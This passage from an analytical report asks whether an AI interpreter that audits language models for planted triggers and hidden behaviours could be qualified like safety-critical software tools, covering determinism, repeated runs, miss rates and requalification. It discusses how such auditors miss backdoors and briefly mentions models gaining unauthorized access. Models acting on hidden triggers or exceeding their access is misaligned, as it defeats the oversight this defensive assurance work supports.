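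Finally, the model may change. A new version has different weights, so the same words, seed and hardware can lead to a different verdict. The company can prevent this if it keeps a copy of the weights, or if the provider offers a fixed version and continues to run it.

| Source of variation | Can the company remove it by fixing settings? |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | Yes, with temperature 0 or a fixed seed |
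| Rounding differences | Only if it also controls the software and hardware |
| Wording | No, apart from its own instructions |
| Model version | Only while the old version remains available |

To reproduce a whole investigation, the company has to fix these things for the target as well. If the target answers a test prompt differently the second time, the interpreter may choose a different next experiment.

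### The determinism rule in aviation

DO-178B defined a deterministic tool as one that gives "the same output for the same input data" as long as its environment stays the same. The FAA's *Order 8110.49* (2003), which told agency staff how to apply DO-178B, confirms that the rule covered both development and verification tools but calls the usual interpretation too restrictive. In the agency's view, a tool is deterministic if the team can establish that every output a given input might produce is correct.

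The order gives the example of a tool that stores engineers' diagrams in tables. The sequence of the table entries affects the output, and the user doesn't control it. The team may still be able to qualify the tool by showing that the output is correct for any sequence. The agency made an exception for tools that affect the final program installed on the aircraft, which must still produce exactly the same output each time.

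A later FAA research report on development tools rejected the broader interpretation for its own purposes, partly because a process that gives two outputs for one input is not a mathematical function. It also found that the determinism requirement had little practical effect. Companies complained that they didn't know how to demonstrate determinism, and the report concluded that the requirement was "not realistically testable". One vendor cited its experience with more than 6,000 models, which had tested determinism only implicitly. Most applicants admitted that they did not usually raise the subject.

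The FAA left the broader interpretation in place for years. Its *Software Approval Guidelines* (2017), a revision of the same order, lists changes to the first three chapters and the appendices but not to the chapter on tools.

The rule's status in DO-178C is less clear. According to the FAA guide to the differences, the new edition replaced the old subsections on tool qualification and moved the process to DO-330. The guide's entries on tool qualification don't mention determinism, and neither do the TQL-5 objectives that Pothon describes. These omissions don't prove that the committee dropped the rule, so a developer would need to check DO-330 and section 12.2 of DO-178C to be sure.

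Even if the strict rule remains, an interpreter could satisfy it. The company would have to run its own copy of the model at temperature 0, on software that always adds numbers in the same order, with the target fixed in the same way. Engineers could then replay a run to investigate a failure. This would not reduce misses, because a deterministic interpreter can still overlook the same trigger every time.

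The FAA's broader interpretation is harder to satisfy. Two reports that find nothing in a clean model may differ in wording and both be correct. But if the interpreter finds a model's trigger in only nine runs out of ten, the tenth report is wrong, so the tool is not deterministic in the FAA's sense. Applied literally, this criterion would exclude any interpreter whose verdict on a faulty model ever changes.

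A tool that uses randomness can still pass. One of the FAA order's examples of a verification tool generates test cases from requirements. If such a tool picked its inputs at random, each run would produce a different set of tests, but a reviewer could compare every test with its requirement, and a separate tool could measure how much of the code the tests ran. If all the possible tests are correct, the generator seems to meet the broader interpretation, and with a fixed seed it would meet the strict one too. A reviewer has no comparable way to establish that an interpreter's null report is correct.

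The broader interpretation is also hard to reconcile with DO-178C's general standard that a tool should give at least as much confidence as the process it replaces. The company's analysts are inconsistent too, and one might notice a suspicious feature in the morning but overlook it late in the afternoon. If the interpreter's verdicts vary but it misses fewer triggers than the analysts do, excluding it would leave the company with the less dependable method.

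### Whether repeated runs cure variation

Users can try to handle varying outputs by running the interpreter several times and investigating whenever at least one run finds a trigger. How well this works depends on why runs miss triggers.

If the interpreter finds each trigger in 35.5% of runs, and the runs are independent, five runs have about an 11% chance (0.645<sup>5</sup>) of all missing a given trigger. The average would also be 35.5% if half the triggers were easy and found in 70% of runs, and half were hard and found in 1%. Five runs would then miss almost none of the easy triggers (0.3<sup>5</sup>) but about 95% of the hard ones (0.99<sup>5</sup>), or 48% of all triggers.

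| Runs per target | Missed, if every trigger is equally hard | Missed, if half are easy and half are hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5% | 64.5% |
| 5 | 11% | 48% |
| 20 | 0.02% | 41% |
| 100 | Almost none | 18% |

The company would need 299 runs on each target to miss fewer than 5% of the hard triggers. It also couldn't use the average to distinguish the two situations, so it would have to run the interpreter many times on each planted trigger and examine each trigger's results separately.

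The 35.5% figure is the actual average for the AuditBench investigator with chat alone, but its results varied by behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues report that it identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but a habit of deferring to users in only 17. If those rates applied to every target with the behavior, all five runs in a set would miss the animal welfare concern about once in a million times and the deference 21% of the time.

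Even the figure for one behavior is an average, because the 64 runs cover four models with 16 runs each. Suppose the 17 successes consisted of all 16 runs on one model and a single run on another. Five runs on a model would then miss the behavior about 68% of the time on average. Extra runs help most with misses that come from chance, such as an unlucky choice of the next experiment. They don't help if the interpreter's instruments can't detect the fault or if it never looks in the right place.

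Repeated runs also produce more false alarms. If each run wrongly flags 5% of clean targets and the errors are independent, at least one of five runs will flag about 23% of them. The company could reduce false alarms by requiring a majority of runs to agree, but it would then miss many real faults. A single run finds the deferring habit 27% of the time (17 successes in 64), but a majority of five runs would find it only 12% of the time. The operational requirements should therefore state the number of runs and the rule for combining them, and the company should apply the same procedure to every test target.

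A different method may be more useful than another run of the same one. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave the investigator summaries of Petri's conversations, it found the deferring habit in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. But it found the concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60, so the summaries helped it find one and made it worse at finding the other. If the results are independent, one run with the summaries and one without would both miss the deferring habit 26% of the time, compared with 54% for two runs without them.

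Pothon's *Dissimilar tools* discusses a similar idea in aviation: whether a team can use two separately developed tools that meet the same operational requirements, either to avoid qualification or as another way to achieve it. DO-330 mentions dissimilar tools as an example of an alternative method but doesn't define how much they reduce the work, and authorities may answer the question differently. Five runs of one interpreter would be a weak example of dissimilar tools because they share the same weights and instruments.

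### Requalification after a change

DO-330 has separate rules for reusing a qualified tool, for changing its environment and for changing the tool itself. According to Pothon, a team can reuse a tool without further work if the required TQL is the same or lower and the tool's version, qualification data, operational requirements and environment are unchanged. The company could reuse its interpreter this way on successive releases of the coding assistant, because each release is new input to the interpreter, as a new source file is to a code checker. A release built on a different base model would fall outside the target family in the operational requirements, so the company would need to revise those requirements and test the interpreter again.

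If only the tool's environment changes, as in Pothon's example of a workstation upgrade, the user can usually handle the analysis without help from the tool's developer. The user has to show that the test environment still represents the one where the tool will run, and review the operational tests. A new computer is unlikely to change a code checker's result for a line of code, but new chips could change the rounding inside a language model. The company would therefore be wise to repeat at least some of its planted-trigger tests after an upgrade.

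When the tool itself changes, the team analyzes the effects and decides what to verify again. The FAA order required this analysis for every change to a qualified tool, including the effects on the product and on other tools. If a vendor changes only how its code checker expands macros, the team may be able to limit its new tests to macros. With a new language model, any of the weights may have changed, and nobody can show that the trigger search doesn't depend on the ones that did, so the company would have to repeat all of its tests.

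IEC 61508 seems stricter, since EL-Sayed summarizes the 2010 edition as requiring the team to qualify each new version of an off-line support tool. But for a T2 tool, such as an interpreter that only reports, requalifying might involve little more than reviewing the new documentation and reassessing how much the company relies on the tool. That would be quick, but it wouldn't show whether the new version still finds triggers.

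Language models change often enough that tools built on them would need regular requalification. Haklay and colleagues built their agent on Claude Opus 4.1, while Khan and colleagues, who published in the same year, used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Lu and colleagues write that existing safety standards are not fully compatible with large AI models, and call for new or extended standards that provide for recertification as the models change.

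Aviation authorities appear more comfortable with models that stay fixed. In its AI principles, the FAA calls for separate assurance methods for "learned" AI, which is static, and "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reports that the first version of a planned standard will cover only frozen models developed through supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. An interpreter with frozen weights would still not be covered if its developer had also trained it by other methods, such as rewarding it for successful investigations. If it used notes from earlier audits in later ones, it would also change from month to month even though its weights stayed the same.

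Repeating the tests is easier than preparing them the first time. The company already has the planted targets and the analysts' results on them, so testing a new version mainly takes computing time and a review of the logs. But each retest can reject a good version. Under the rule that requires 29 out of 29 triggers, a version that finds 98% of triggers passes only 56% of the time. A larger test that allows some misses would reject fewer good versions, but someone would have to build more targets.

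Testing each new version also gives bad versions more chances to pass. A version that misses one trigger in ten has a 4.7% chance of finding all 29. If the company tested a different version with that miss rate each month, the chance that at least one passed during the year would be about 44%. The risk would be highest if the company kept trying versions until one passed and reported only that result. The company should therefore record the failures, and replace some targets between tests so that nobody can gradually tune the interpreter to a familiar set.

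The company can avoid much of this work by keeping one version of the interpreter for as long as the assistant's base model stays the same. A new base model requires new tests anyway, so the company could update both together. It might then have to use an old interpreter for months after a better one became available, but it could meanwhile use the new one to find leads, which requires no qualification.

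### Hosted models that change without notice

The company can freeze the interpreter only if it controls the model. If it rents the model through another firm's online service, the name in its request may refer to whatever version the provider currently offers. The provider might also change the software that runs the model, or the hidden instructions it adds to each request, without changing the name. The tool and its environment can then both change without the impact analysis that DO-330 expects, because the company doesn't know about the changes.

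A contract could require the provider to keep a fixed version and announce any changes. Or the company could build its interpreter on a model with downloadable weights and run it on its own machines. That option gives the company the most control, but the model might be less capable than the best hosted one, and the qualification test would have to show whether it was good enough.

The company could also test the interpreter on five targets with known triggers before every audit. This would reveal a severe decline, but it couldn't replace requalification. If the detection rate fell from 95% to 50%, the interpreter would find all five targets only about 3% of the time. But if the rate fell to 80%, it would still find all five 33% of the time. The company would also have frequent false warnings to investigate, because an unchanged interpreter with a 95% detection rate would miss at least one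 target in 23% of audits.

### What a record of past use can show

A record showing that the interpreter had worked in the past could reduce the need for testing. DO-178B let a team use a trial period to demonstrate that a tool met its operational requirements. According to the FAA research report, the team would verify the tool's output during the trial and record, analyze and correct any problems. The agency's 2003 order also allowed service history as evidence for tools that were already in use before DO-178B.

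Pothon explains that DO-330's guidance on service history is equivalent to DO-178C's guidance for airborne software. He suspects that earning credit for service history is still very difficult for airborne software, but sees better prospects for tools. He gives the example of a team that gradually moves a tool from TQL-5 to TQL-4 and uses the tool's service history to help argue for dropping other checks.

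Convincing records can take a very long time to build up. EL-Sayed works through an example for software inside a safety device. If failures occur at random at a constant average rate, the chance of at least one failure in *t* hours is

*P* = 1 − e<sup>−*t*/*M*</sup>

where *M* is the mean time between failures. Suppose the team wants to claim with 95% confidence that *M* is at least one million hours. It needs a failure-free period so long that a device with a mean of exactly one million hours would have had a 95% chance of failing during it. Setting *P* to 0.95 gives *t* = 3 million hours. That is 342 years for one device, or 125 days for 1,000 devices running continuously. For 99% confidence, the team needs 4.6 million hours.

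This calculation assumes that people notice failures. If a pressure controller stops working, somebody will probably find out, but when an interpreter misses a trigger, it produces an ordinary null report, and the company may never learn that the report was wrong. Anthropic's first search for unauthorized access by its models would have counted as a success until staff found by chance the incident it had missed.

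Hours of running time are also the wrong unit. An interpreter can't miss a trigger in a model that has none, so an audit of a clean model provides no evidence about misses. The record should count audits of models that have triggers, and only those where somebody would have noticed a miss. Suppose the company has completed *n* audits, a share *f* of the models had triggers, and a share *q* of missed triggers later come to light. If nobody has discovered a miss, the highest miss rate consistent with the record at 95% confidence is roughly

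*m* = 3/(*n f q*)

If all 300 audited models had triggers and every miss would have come to light, the miss rate would be at most about 1%. If only one model in ten had a trigger and only one miss in ten came to light, the formula would give an upper limit of 100%. In that case, an interpreter that missed every trigger would still have about a 5% chance of completing the 300 audits with no known misses. At one audit a month, those audits would take the company 25 years.

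The company also doesn't know *f* or *q*, so it can't calculate how strong the evidence from its own record is. And the record covers only one version of the interpreter. After an update, the earlier audits may suggest that the general method works, but they don't show that the new language model is as good at applying it.

The draft third edition of IEC 61508 gives past use a limited role. According to EL-Sayed's tables, the draft highly recommends a record of successful use at usage level 2 but only recommends it at levels 3 and 4, where the emphasis moves to how the developer built the tool. EL-Sayed's sample justification under the 2010 edition relies on informal evidence, namely that a compiler is highly regarded in the industry and that the developers have used it successfully in many projects. Users of a compiler have some chance of noticing a wrong translation when they test the program,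 but an interpreter could earn the same reputation by producing clear, plausible reports while missing most of the triggers.

The company would learn about at least some misses if the analysts kept reading all the features during a trial period, or if it secretly planted triggers. At one planted trigger a month, collecting the 29 results needed to support a 90% detection rate would take 29 months, and the company would have to use the same version of the interpreter throughout.
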